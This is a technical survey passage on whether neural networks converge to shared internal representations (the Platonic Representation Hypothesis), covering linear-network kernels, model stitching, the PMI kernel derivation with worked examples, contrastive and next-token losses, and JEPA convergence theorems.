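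A bias toward simplicity can also lead models to agree on the wrong thing. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, connect this bias to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an accidental clue. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a green background is an easier clue than the shape of a cow, and all the networks may learn to use it. Pictures of cows on beaches would remove the shortcut, so the simplicity argument depends on varied enough tasks.

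### A linear network that needs all three

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution for a network simple enough to analyse completely. It has two layers and no nonlinearity:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

The vector $W_1 x$ is the representation of input $x$. Suppose there are two inputs and two tasks, one for each output, and that solving both requires

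$$W_2 W_1 = M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training on the first output alone would leave the second row of $M$ undetermined, so the network must be trained on both outputs. It also needs enough capacity, which here means two hidden neurons, because a single neuron passes on only one number and cannot supply two independent outputs.

The tasks and the capacity now fix the network's behaviour, but they don't fix its representation. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves the product unchanged, because $A^{-1}A$ cancels. The table compares two solutions, the second of which uses

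$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of $W_1$ | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (2, 1) |
| Rows of $W_2$ | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (−1, 1) |
| Representation of input (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Representation of input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of the two | 0 | 0.71 |
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 15 |

Both networks give the same output for every possible input, but the first represents the two inputs as unrelated and the second as fairly similar.

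A preference for small weights settles the matter in favour of the first network. To see why, let $P = W_1^\top W_1$, which determines the kernel. Since $W_2 = MW_1^{-1}$, the sum of squared weights is

$$\lVert W_1 \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2 = \text{tr}(P) + \text{tr}(M^\top M P^{-1})$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives $P^2 = M^\top M$. The only positive solution is $P = (M^\top M)^{1/2}$, so the kernel is unique. The weights can still differ by a rotation $R$, because $RW_1$ gives the same $P$ as $W_1$. The calculation assumes a square, invertible $M$, but Braun and colleagues prove the general case.

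A different kind of simplicity gives a different kernel. One could minimise the squares of the representations and of the second layer's weights, instead of the squares of all weights. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), minimising the weights gives representations with a cosine similarity of 0.89, and the alternative gives 0.78. The two rules give the same cosine similarities if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A third rule, minimising the size of the product $W_2W_1$, barely constrains the kernel. Simplicity therefore predicts convergence to a single kernel only if "simple" is defined specifically.

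Braun and colleagues also looked for a practical advantage that would favour one kernel. They found that resistance to noise in the weights does, and that it selects the solution with the smallest representations. Low error on new data does not favour one kernel, because networks with very different kernels can generalise equally well. Resistance to noise in the inputs does not favour one either. In these networks, some pressure towards small or robust solutions would therefore explain convergence, but good performance alone does not.

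### How much freedom nonlinear networks have

Nonlinear networks can also behave identically with different kernels. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the table of its activations for 1,024 digits formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. Ordinary training doesn't produce activations like these, so something other than the labels must lead it to favour some solutions over others.

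Huh and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Balestriero and Baraniuk that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations. The elephant network shows that such a result cannot hold for all networks with the same predictions.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that the freedom is smaller under certain conditions. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. Suppose a linear map, possibly with a constant shift, translates one network's representations into another's both before and after the ReLU. Such a map can't remove a kink, so the second network must have a neuron with a kink in the same place. This rules out most choices of $A$ and leaves mainly reordering and rescaling of neurons.

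They measure a task's difficulty by $m$, the smallest number of neurons in a layer whose nonlinearity a network must use to solve it. If the layer has $d$ neurons, the share that match between the two networks is at least

$$\text{matched share} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

If a task needs 60 neurons, a match is guaranteed for 60% of a 100-neuron layer. A second theorem applies to networks without redundant neurons. If their final layers match up to a linear map, their earlier layers must match too, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that brains and artificial networks will probably inevitably have similar representations when both are minimal solutions to hard tasks.

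As they acknowledge, it is unknown whether real networks and brains are minimal in this sense. The guarantee also fits poorly with the capacity hypothesis, because for the same task it ensures a match for only 6% of the neurons in a layer of 1,000. Larger networks may well match more than that, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Matching neurons do not guarantee matching kernels either. One network might have ten copies of a neuron where the other has one, with each copy's outgoing weights a tenth as large. The two networks' outputs would agree, but the copied neuron would count ten times as much in the first network's kernel. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing such redundancy before comparing kernels. This would be a good test for a shared core, but it would not show that the original representations had converged.

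### Two skulls

Kumar and colleagues' picture-drawing networks show how much two internal solutions can differ. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel produces one picture, which displays the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden neuron also produces a picture, so researchers can see the final image take shape layer by layer.

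One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers. They then used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. Its picture looks identical to the original.

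In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. It builds the skull from 24 distinct patterns. The SGD network uses many more, which look disorganised and become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink, whereas in the SGD network it distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one concept into several pieces and mixes unrelated concepts.

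Because a rotation could make a tidy representation look messy, Kumar and colleagues also plotted the networks' principal components and changed many weights at once in random directions. The difference remained, and it also appeared in two other Picbreeder images and in ReLU networks.

This result is evidence against the capacity and simplicity hypotheses. The SGD network had the same architecture as the evolved one, so it could have represented the same tidy solution, but training found one with far more patterns than necessary. SGD may favour a kind of simplicity that the number of patterns doesn't measure, but then proponents of the simplicity hypothesis have to specify which kind.

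It is much weaker evidence about the multitask hypothesis, because a single picture is a very narrow task and should leave many solutions open. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many different skulls might eventually produce a unified representation, but they did not test this. The platonic hypothesis also mostly concerns networks trained by SGD, and they did not show that two such networks differ from each other. Both could be fractured in similar ways.

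How the search proceeds seems to matter more than whether people guide it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained with SGD, although its neurons did not correspond neatly to features such as the mouth. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses pairs of networks that produce identical pictures to study whether internal organisation affects how well a network retains old knowledge while learning something new.

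### Stitching a network to noise

Smith and colleagues used model stitching to test whether networks that can be joined must contain the same information. In one pair, the first network had learned to sort plain coloured squares, and the second had learned to recognise greyscale digits. On its own, the digit network labelled 99.0% of digits correctly. When the researchers fed the digit network representations of coloured squares through the stitching layer, it sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, even though the pictures contained no digits.

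They then replaced the first network with random numbers, generating a cluster of random vectors for each class and stitching these into a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was below 5% when they stitched the vectors in at the first two positions, but 97% at the third and 100% after that, compared with 76% for the original network on real photographs. In another test, they connected an image classifier to the last layer of a birdsong classifier, which then sorted pictures into ten classes with 88% accuracy.

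The most likely explanation, as Smith and colleagues argue, is that stitching needs only well-separated clusters. The stitching layer learns from labels where to send each cluster, and the receiving network then classifies it. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues spread the noise within each cluster more widely. Successful stitching therefore shows that image classifiers separate the same classes, but not that they use the same visual features to do so.

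*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts this criticism and attributes the problem to standard stitching, which doesn't account for the input changes each network is insensitive to. For example, changing the background colour should change a colour classifier's answer but not a digit classifier's. A stitching test that accounts for these differences could still be used to compare networks.

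Huh and colleagues rely mainly on kernels. Smith and colleagues did not test kernels, but these have a milder version of the same weakness. For example, a set of 1,000 pictures might show ten digits, with 100 pictures of each digit on its own background colour. A network that sorts by colour and a network that sorts by digit would group these pictures into the same ten classes. If the networks agreed on nothing else, they would still share about one in ten neighbours, for a mutual k-NN score of 0.10 at k = 10, which is ten times the chance level. Pictures with mismatched digits and colours would reveal the difference between the networks.

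### Experiments that vary one cause

The multitask hypothesis has the most direct test. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on facts about 5,075 real cities. The models received only code numbers and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, and never the cities' coordinates. With seven kinds of question, Park could vary the number of tasks while keeping the world and the architecture the same.

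Models trained on one task represented the cities in quite different ways. Learning distances produced thread-like shapes, while learning angles produced a curved surface. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Their average CKA similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Models could learn all but one of the tasks alone to high accuracy, and Park left that task out of the average, so better performance doesn't explain the increase in similarity. Width doesn't explain it either, since the models shared an architecture.

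The linear network suggests how different tasks can lead to the same kernel. With small weights, the kernel depends on $M^\top M$, which is a sum with one term for each task:

$$M^\top M = \sum_t m_t m_t^\top$$

Here $m_t$ is the row of $M$ for task $t$, written as a column. Two large sets of tasks will give nearly the same sum, up to scale, if they depend on the inputs in similar proportions. If one set mostly concerns position and the other population, their kernels can remain different no matter how many tasks each set contains.

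Park's tasks all depend on position, which makes agreement easier. With only seven tasks, two sets that don't overlap can't both contain more than three, so the experiment also provides little evidence about models with thousands of tasks. Park calls the result partial evidence for the multitask hypothesis.

A further test shows that a model can have a good map without having a unified one. Park trained a model on all seven tasks, and its main components formed a recognisable world map. He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and taught the model about them through one task at a time. When the model learned about the cities through angles, it could use them in the other tasks too, but when it learned their distances, it could answer only distance questions about them. We would expect this failure from a fractured representation, although the training method could also have caused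 it.

Some researchers have varied capacity while holding nearly everything else fixed, with mixed results. In the language-model families studied by You and colleagues, larger models agreed more with vision models, though models in a family sometimes also differ in their amount of training. Raugel and colleagues found that size made little difference to how brain-like their networks became. Kornblith and colleagues' result for wider networks relies on CKA, which width inflates. None of these experiments tests the assumption that there is a single best representation for large networks to find.

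The simplicity hypothesis rests mostly on argument. Braun and colleagues show that the right preference determines the kernel in a linear network, but they do not show that this preference grows with size or makes large networks more alike. Proofs about particular training methods can specify which solutions those methods allow without relying on a general claim about simplicity. An experiment could train networks of several sizes on the same tasks, vary only the strength of weight decay at each size, and compare the kernels of networks that started from different random weights. If simplicity drives convergence, stronger weight decay should make these kernels more alike, even among networks that perform equally well.

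## The pointwise mutual information kernel as the proposed endpoint

Broad tasks, large networks and a preference for simple solutions might make kernels more alike without determining which kernel they approach. Huh and colleagues propose a specific kernel, in which the similarity of two observations equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than by chance. They derive this result for an idealised world and one type of learner, and call it "just one concrete candidate" for the platonic representation.

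The idea comes from research on word vectors. The skip-gram version of word2vec learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved that this method implicitly factors a table of PMI values, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) recounts. Huh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to events in the world and to any kind of data that records them.

### From events to a kernel

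The idealised world is a sequence of discrete events $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ with an unknown joint distribution $\mathbb{P}(Z)$. An event can be the state of the world at one moment, or anything else that labels the observations. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation. This step is deterministic and bijective, so an event always produces the same observation and no two events share one.

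Two observations co-occur if they lie at most $T_{\text{window}}$ steps apart. Their co-occurrence probability is

$$P_{\text{coor}}(x_a, x_b) \propto \sum_{|t-t'| \le T_{\text{window}}} \mathbb{P}(X_t = x_a,\, X_{t'} = x_b)$$

The sum includes each pair of times in both orders, so $P_{\text{coor}}$ is symmetric. Summing it over all $x_b$ gives $P(x_a)$, the overall probability of $x_a$.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell two kinds apart. Positive pairs come from $P_{\text{coor}}$. In negative pairs, each member comes independently from $P$. If a share $\pi$ of all pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular pair is positive:

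$$\text{odds}(x_a, x_b) = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{coor}}(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}$$

The logarithm of the last fraction is the PMI. The learner scores each pair by the inner product of its two vectors, and the best possible score equals the log odds:

$$f_X(x_a)^\top f_X(x_b) = c + K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a, x_b), \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Many contrastive learners instead use a loss called InfoNCE, in which they pick the true partner of $x_a$ from several candidates. Only the differences between the candidates' scores matter, so adding the same number $c(x_a)$ to all of them has no effect. This seems to allow a different offset for each observation. But the inner product and the PMI both stay the same when $x_a$ and $x_b$ trade places, which requires

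$$K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a, x_b) + c(x_a) = K_{\text{PMI}}(x_b, x_a) + c(x_b)$$

The two PMI terms cancel, leaving $c(x_a) = c(x_b)$ for every pair. The offset is therefore a single constant.

The last step extends the result to other modalities. A bijective observation only relabels events, so observations co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them. For images $X$ and text $Y$,

$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b) \rangle - c_X = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a, z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b) \rangle - c_Y$$

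Subtracting each model's average vector removes the constants. The two models' vectors can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, and their linear CKA is 1. The proposed endpoint therefore predicts that distances as well as neighbours will match across models, which is a closer match than existing vision and language models show.

### An example with three events

Suppose the only events are rain (A), wind (B) and sunshine (C), with these co-occurrence probabilities:

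| | Rain | Wind | Sunshine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Wind | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Sunshine | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

Rain and wind would occur together with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if they were independent. Their PMI is log(0.10/0.09) = 0.105. The other values follow in the same way:

| PMI | Rain | Wind | Sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
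| Rain | 0.511 | 0.105 | −0.875 |
| Wind | 0.105 | 0.511 | −0.875 |
| Sunshine | −0.875 | −0.875 | 0.629 |

If a camera turns the three events into pictures and a writer turns them into words, the row labels change but the numbers stay the same. A vision model and a language model would both have this table as their target.

However, no real vectors have these inner products. The diagonal gives the squared length of each vector, so the vector for rain would have a length of √0.511 = 0.715 and the one for sunshine √0.629 = 0.793. The cosine similarity between them would be −0.875/(0.715 × 0.793) = −1.54, but a cosine can't be lower than −1.

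Adding a constant to every entry solves the problem, because it lengthens the vectors and makes the negative entries less negative. The smallest constant that works for all three events is 0.213. The vectors then lie in a plane, with rain at (0.722, 0.450), wind at (0.722, −0.450) and sunshine at (−0.917, 0). Larger constants also work but require a third dimension.

The constant does not affect the distances between vectors:

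$$\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert^2 = K(a,a) + K(b,b) - 2K(a,b) = \log \frac{P_{\text{coor}}(a,a)\, P_{\text{coor}}(b,b)}{P_{\text{coor}}(a,b)^2}$$

Rain is therefore 0.90 from wind and 1.70 from sunshine, whatever the offset.

### When vectors with this kernel exist

In the version with positive and negative pairs, the share of positive pairs determines the offset, so the learner cannot adjust it. With equal numbers of both, the offset is zero and the weather example has no exact solution. An exact solution would require at least 55% of the pairs to be positive. Real training usually has more negative pairs than positive ones, and five negatives for each positive would give an offset of −1.6. InfoNCE avoids this problem, as does a learner that can add its own constant to every score.

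For some worlds, no offset is enough, because the distance formula gives a negative squared distance when two events occur together more often than they recur near themselves. Text contains many such pairs, such as "Hong" and "Kong": "Hong" often appears next to "Kong" but rarely next to another "Hong".

Goldberg and Levy (2014) use a similar argument in *word2vec Explained* to explain why word2vec gives each word two vectors, one as a central word and one as a context word. Words rarely appear in their own context, so a model with one vector per word would need a low inner product between a word's vector and itself. Two vectors solve this problem, but PMI then describes inner products between central-word vectors and context-word vectors. The kernel of the central-word vectors alone can be different.

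Huh and colleagues' formula is more forgiving, because it counts every moment as co-occurring with itself. An appendix to their paper gives a condition that guarantees a suitable offset. Suppose there are $N$ events, and the PMI between any two different events lies between $\log \rho_{\min}$ and $\log \rho_{\min} + \delta$, with no value above zero. Vectors then exist if every event satisfies

$$\frac{P_{\text{coor}}(z_i \mid z_i)}{P_{\text{coor}}(z_i)} \ge e^{N\delta} \rho_{\min}$$

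The left side measures how much more likely an event is to occur near another occurrence of itself than in general. The proof uses an offset that makes each diagonal entry at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The entries of any symmetric table with this property can be written as inner products of real vectors.

The exponential makes the condition very strict. With 1,000 equally common events, the left side cannot exceed 1,000. If $\rho_{\min}$ is 0.5, then $\delta$ can be at most about 0.008, so all pairs of different events must have almost the same PMI, which would leave very little structure for a model to learn.

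Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and point out that models can converge without representing the PMI kernel exactly. The condition is also not necessary, because suitable vectors exist in the weather example even though the positive PMI between rain and wind violates it. A necessary condition is that the table never assigns a negative squared length to a combination of vectors whose weights add up to zero, such as $f(a) - f(b)$. Bangachev and colleagues object that nothing justifies assuming this of real data.

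Bangachev and colleagues also question whether real representations have enough dimensions. An exact fit can require almost as many dimensions as there are events, and Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes at least as many dimensions as words. Actual models describe billions of data points with a few thousand numbers each. A good fit is therefore possible only if a few thousand directions capture most of the PMI table, and the researchers know of no evidence that they do. Even with too few dimensions for a good fit, models could still converge if they all kept the same main directions.

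### The colour study

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours, where the results can be compared with human perception. In the CIELAB colour space, the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) had already compared CIELAB with vectors learned from text. They ranked all pairs of 18 common colour words by similarity in each space, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree.

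| Source of the word vectors | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, word without context, best layer | 0.33 |
| BERT, word in random web sentences, best layer | 0.26 |
| ELECTRA, word in random web sentences, best layer | 0.25 |
| fastText | 0.23 |
| PMI, window of 3 words | 0.17 |
| PMI, window of 1 word | 0.14 |
| PMI, window of 2 words | 0.11 |

A τ of 0.26 means the two rankings agree on about 63% of comparisons, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on half. The match came mainly from broad groups of colors. For example, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink in both CIELAB and BERT, but the order within such groups did not match consistently. Abdou and colleagues also found that larger language models matched CIELAB better than smaller ones.

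Huh and colleagues added a version based on images. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from the small photographs in CIFAR-10, rounded them to a grid, and counted how often two colours appeared within four pixels of each other. They calculated the PMI of each pair of colours and treated pairs with low PMI as dissimilar.

For text, the researchers put 20 colour words into three short sentences, such as "The color of this thing is red", and measured the distances between the resulting vectors. They got one set of vectors from RoBERTa, which learned to predict missing words, and another from SimCSE, a contrastive model.

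They then turned each set of dissimilarities into a three-dimensional layout using multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that their distances fit a given table as closely as possible. They kept the best of 1,000 attempts and rotated, shifted, scaled and, where necessary, flipped it to match CIELAB. Similar colours lie near each other in all the layouts, and Huh and colleagues conclude that images and text recover "roughly" the same perceptual representation.

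They judged this match by eye and did not report a correlation. The image layout shows pixel colours, while the text layouts show 20 words, so the study does not directly measure how well distances in the two agree. A simple check would be to compute Kendall's τ between the image and text distances for the same 20 colours.

The study is also an incomplete test of the PMI kernel. Only the image layout uses PMI, and it converts PMI to distance by subtracting each value from the highest one instead of using the formula that follows from the kernel. The text layouts come from trained models, and nobody checked whether their inner products equal the PMI of colour words. Abdou and colleagues calculated PMI from text, but they listed each colour word's PMI with every word in the vocabulary and compared the lists. Two colours therefore counted as similar if they appeared with the same words, whether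 or not they appeared together.

Smooth shading may explain much of the image result. Neighbouring pixels on a curved red object have slightly different shades of red, so similar colours tend to occur side by side. This is a real regularity of the visible world, but colour is an especially favourable example, because some things that often appear together, such as a dog and its lead, are not alike.

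### Discrete events and what each dataset records

Counting co-occurrences requires observations that repeat. Words repeat, but almost no photograph appears twice pixel for pixel. If each photograph is a separate event, most pairs never co-occur, and their measured PMI is minus infinity. A network can learn something useful from such data only by treating similar photographs alike, and how it does so depends on its architecture. The colour study grouped similar shades with a rounding grid, counting two shades as the same event if they fell into the same cell. Huh and colleagues leave continuous worlds to future work.

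"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that its mathematical argument holds strictly only for bijective observations, in which each event corresponds to exactly one observation and each observation to exactly one event. If there were three possible events and a writer called two of them, rain and wind, "bad weather", a language model trained on that writing would have only two events to learn.

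Even bijective observations can produce different kernels if the datasets record events at different rates. Bangachev and colleagues raise the concern that the PMI table may differ between datasets and modalities. Suppose writers describe all the rain and wind but only a random half of the sunny moments. If we count only pairs from different moments, the PMI of rain and wind falls from 0.105 to −0.114, although the weather has not changed.

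The distances are more robust. Leaving out half of the sunny moments halves the rain–sunshine pairs and cuts the sunshine–sunshine pairs to a quarter. These changes cancel in the distance formula, so rain stays 0.90 from wind and 1.70 from sunshine. This is a strength of the PMI kernel, because photographers and writers record some things more often than others. The changes do not cancel if reporting depends on combinations of events. If writers mention rain mainly when it interrupts sunshine, rain and sunshine will be closer together in a language model than in a vision model.

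### The choice of window

A learner's kernel also depends on how far apart two events can be and still count as co-occurring. Suppose the events are the four seasons, repeating in order. With a window of one season, winter co-occurs with itself, spring and autumn. With a window of two seasons, it also co-occurs with the summer before and the summer after.

| Pair of seasons | PMI, window of 1 | PMI, window of 2 |
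|---|---|---|
| The same season | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Neighbouring seasons | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Opposite seasons | −∞ | 0.47 |

Winter and summer go from never co-occurring to having the highest PMI. Two learners could therefore observe the same world without error and have different targets. Inner products can't reproduce either table exactly because they are always finite, and because in the second table opposite seasons co-occur more often than a season co-occurs with itself. Real events are much less regular, so the effect would usually be weaker.

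The choice matters in practice too. Word2vec deletes many frequent words before it counts neighbours, which lets the window reach farther. Goldberg and Levy suggest that this makes the similarities more topical. Contrastive vision models often use two altered copies of one picture as a positive pair, rather than two observations from the same time window. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) shows that the choice of alterations implicitly defines the kernel. For example, if the alterations include colour changes, a red car and a blue car can become a positive pair.

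Pairs can also be too similar for a model to learn from them how different states are related. For a related type of model, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) shows that if both members of a pair always show the same state, the pair kernel becomes the identity, and two trained encoders can learn unrelated representations. Vision and language models would therefore need comparable windows to have the same target, but there is no obvious way to match a few words of text to a few seconds of video or a crop of a photograph.

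### Pairs of events and the joint distribution

The hypothesis concerns a representation of the joint distribution over events, but the PMI kernel contains only statistics about pairs. For example, coin flips could come in groups of three, where the first two are random and the third is heads if they differ and tails if they match. Any two flips are independent, so the PMI kernel is the same as for a fair coin, even though anyone who knows the rule can predict every third flip from the two before it.

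The kernel also does not capture the order of events, because $P_{\text{coor}}$ is symmetric. The kernel is the same whether thunder follows lightning or precedes it. In a critique of the platonic hypothesis in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) argues that even a complete joint distribution would not always identify causes.

Models trained to predict long sequences can learn the order of events and combinations of three or more events. The PMI kernel could still describe some of the structure these models share, but a model that had learned only this kernel would contain less information about the world than existing language models do.

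### Other contrastive losses

The derivation also assumes a particular form of contrastive learning. Most contrastive models scale every vector to the same length, which makes all diagonal entries of the kernel equal. In the weather example, the diagonal entries are 0.511 and 0.629, so vectors of equal length cannot reproduce the table exactly.

Some models, including Google's SigLIP, also learn a temperature, a number that multiplies all the inner products. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that SigLIP's loss can then approach zero whenever every matching image–caption pair has a higher inner product than every mismatched pair. Matching pairs could score 0.9 and mismatched pairs 0.1, or the scores could be 0.4 and 0.3. A large enough multiplier makes the predictions nearly certain in either case, so the loss does not single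 out one kernel.

This result assumes that each image matches exactly one caption. In the world Huh and colleagues model, an event has many possible partners with different probabilities, so the learner can never predict the partner with certainty. This uncertainty ties the inner products to PMI. Image–caption datasets look more like the one-to-one case, although a network that treats similar captions alike may behave more like the probabilistic one.

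Other methods may have a different target. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis* connects VICReg, another way of learning from paired views, to the probability ratio inside the PMI rather than its logarithm. For rain and wind, this ratio is 1.11. The two kernels can have quite different shapes because the logarithm exaggerates differences between very rare pairs, whose ratios are all close to zero.

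### Next-token prediction

The language models in the 2024 survey learned by predicting the next token, and Bangachev and colleagues point out that the relevance of PMI to such models is unclear. There is a connection. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) uses the identity

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

to obtain PMI from a generative model. A language model that predicts the next token $v$ well in a context $X$ must therefore contain information about how strongly $v$ and $X$ are associated. Its last layer multiplies a vector for the context, $\Theta(X)$, by a vector for each token, $E_v$, and a perfect model has

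$$\langle E_v, \Theta(X) \rangle = \text{PMI}(v, X) + \log P(v) + c(X)$$

As in word2vec, the equation relates PMI to inner products between two kinds of vectors. The similarity scores use inner products between contexts, such as two captions, which the equation doesn't determine. Accurate prediction determines the context vectors only up to an invertible linear map, as in the two-layer linear network, so something else has to determine their kernel.

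Studies of simplified language models suggest which representations training might select. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) approximates the arrangement of context vectors by how much the contexts' sets of possible next words overlap. "She sat on the" and "He painted the" would have similar vectors because many of the same nouns can follow both, even if the two phrases never appear in the same text. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), the vectors keep growing as the penalty on their size goes to zero, and only their directions settle. Their table of inner products would therefore never become fixed, although their cosine similarities could still converge.

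*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) proves a more precise result for token vectors: if a model predicts tokens accurately, tokens that occur in similar contexts have nearby vectors, with looser guarantees for rare tokens. Wang measures the difference between contexts by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

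*Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation* (2023) distinguishes related words, which often appear together, from similar words, which occur in similar contexts and can replace each other. "Coffee" and "cup" are related, while "coffee" and "tea" are similar. PMI measures relatedness, but Wang's result concerns similarity.

The difference also changes the distances in the weather example. If the context of an event is one co-occurring event, the context of rain is rain half the time, wind a third of the time and sunshine a sixth of the time. The Hellinger distance is 0.13 between the contexts of rain and wind, and 0.44 between those of rain and sunshine. Sunshine is therefore 3.4 times as far from rain as wind is, compared with 1.9 times under the PMI kernel. Wind is the nearest neighbour of rain under both measures, but the relative distances differ. Real vision and language models show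 a similar pattern, and differences between their training objectives could produce some of it even if the models learned about the same events.

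## Later convergence theorems and the training runs that test them

The PMI derivation covers one kind of contrastive learner in an idealised world. Researchers have since proved that some other training methods also lead separate models to the same representation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves this for a family of methods in current use, and tests the theorem's predictions by training text models on texts from up to 940 million web images.

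### Learning from pairs of views

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from pairs of observations that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph. An encoder turns each observation into a vector, and training makes one vector predictable from the other. In the version that Balestriero and LeCun analyse, the two vectors should be equal. A network could achieve this by giving every input the same vector, so the loss includes a second term to prevent this collapse. One option is whitening, which requires every entry of the vectors to have mean 0 and variance 1, and any two entries to be uncorrelated.

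The theorem describes a world with finitely many states $z$. Modality $m$ turns each state into an observation $g_m(z)$, and no two states produce the same one. Training draws pairs of states from a distribution $\pi$, and the encoder $f$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,z') \sim \pi} \lVert f(g_m(z)) - f(g_m(z')) \rVert^2 + \Omega(f)$$

where $\Omega$ prevents collapse. If an image model and a text model learn from the same $\pi$, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then their representations differ only by a rotation.

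To prove this, let $h(z) = f(g_m(z))$. Every observation identifies its state, so choosing an encoder for images amounts to choosing a function $h$ of the state, and the same is true for text. Written in terms of $h$, the loss does not depend on the modality, so both models solve the same problem.

The harder part is uniqueness. With whitening and vectors of $k$ numbers, the first term of the loss becomes

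$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z) - h(z') \rVert^2 = 2k - 2\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\big[h_j(z)\,h_j(z')\big]$$

Training thus optimizes for the $k$ uncorrelated functions of the state that correlate most strongly across pairs. These functions are unique up to rotation if the $k$th correlation is higher than the next one.

For the earlier table of rain, wind and sunshine, the two correlations are 0.58 and 0.17. A model that represents each event with one number will therefore assign 0.82 to both rain and wind and −1.22 to sunshine, or the same values with the signs reversed.

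This endpoint differs from the PMI kernel. With two numbers per event, whitening stretches the weaker direction until it varies as much as the stronger one. Rain is then closer to sunshine (2.42) than to wind (2.58), although it occurs more often with wind. All the models would have the same distances between events, but those distances would not reflect how often the events occur together.

### Imperfect pairs

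Image and text models rarely learn from exactly the same pairs. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be their tables of pair probabilities, rescaled by how common each state is, and let $\delta$ be the gap between the $k$th correlation and the next. With whitening, the distance left after the best rotation $Q$ satisfies

$$\min_Q \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_1(z) - Q h_2(z) \rVert^2} \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2k}}{\delta}\, \lVert K_1 - K_2 \rVert$$

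In the weather example with one number per event, $\delta$ is 0.42. If the tables differ by 0.05, the distance is at most 0.34, compared with 1.41 for unrelated representations. If $\delta$ were only 0.05, the limit would be 2.83, which even unrelated representations satisfy. The guarantee is therefore weak for directions whose correlations are nearly equal.

Pairs can also share details that only one modality records, such as the lighting in a photograph or the wording of a caption. Two crops of one photograph have the same lighting, so a JEPA may use some of its $k$ numbers to represent it. No caption records the lighting, so each number used this way adds at least 2 to the squared distance, out of a maximum of $2k$. Two photographs of one scene under different light avoid this problem. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs good views and call two altered copies of one observation bad views.

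### Next-token prediction as a method with bad views

The loss of a language model for context $c$ and next token $y$ has a similar form:

$$-\log p(y \mid c) = -\langle h(c), w_y \rangle + \log \sum_v e^{\langle h(c), w_v \rangle}$$

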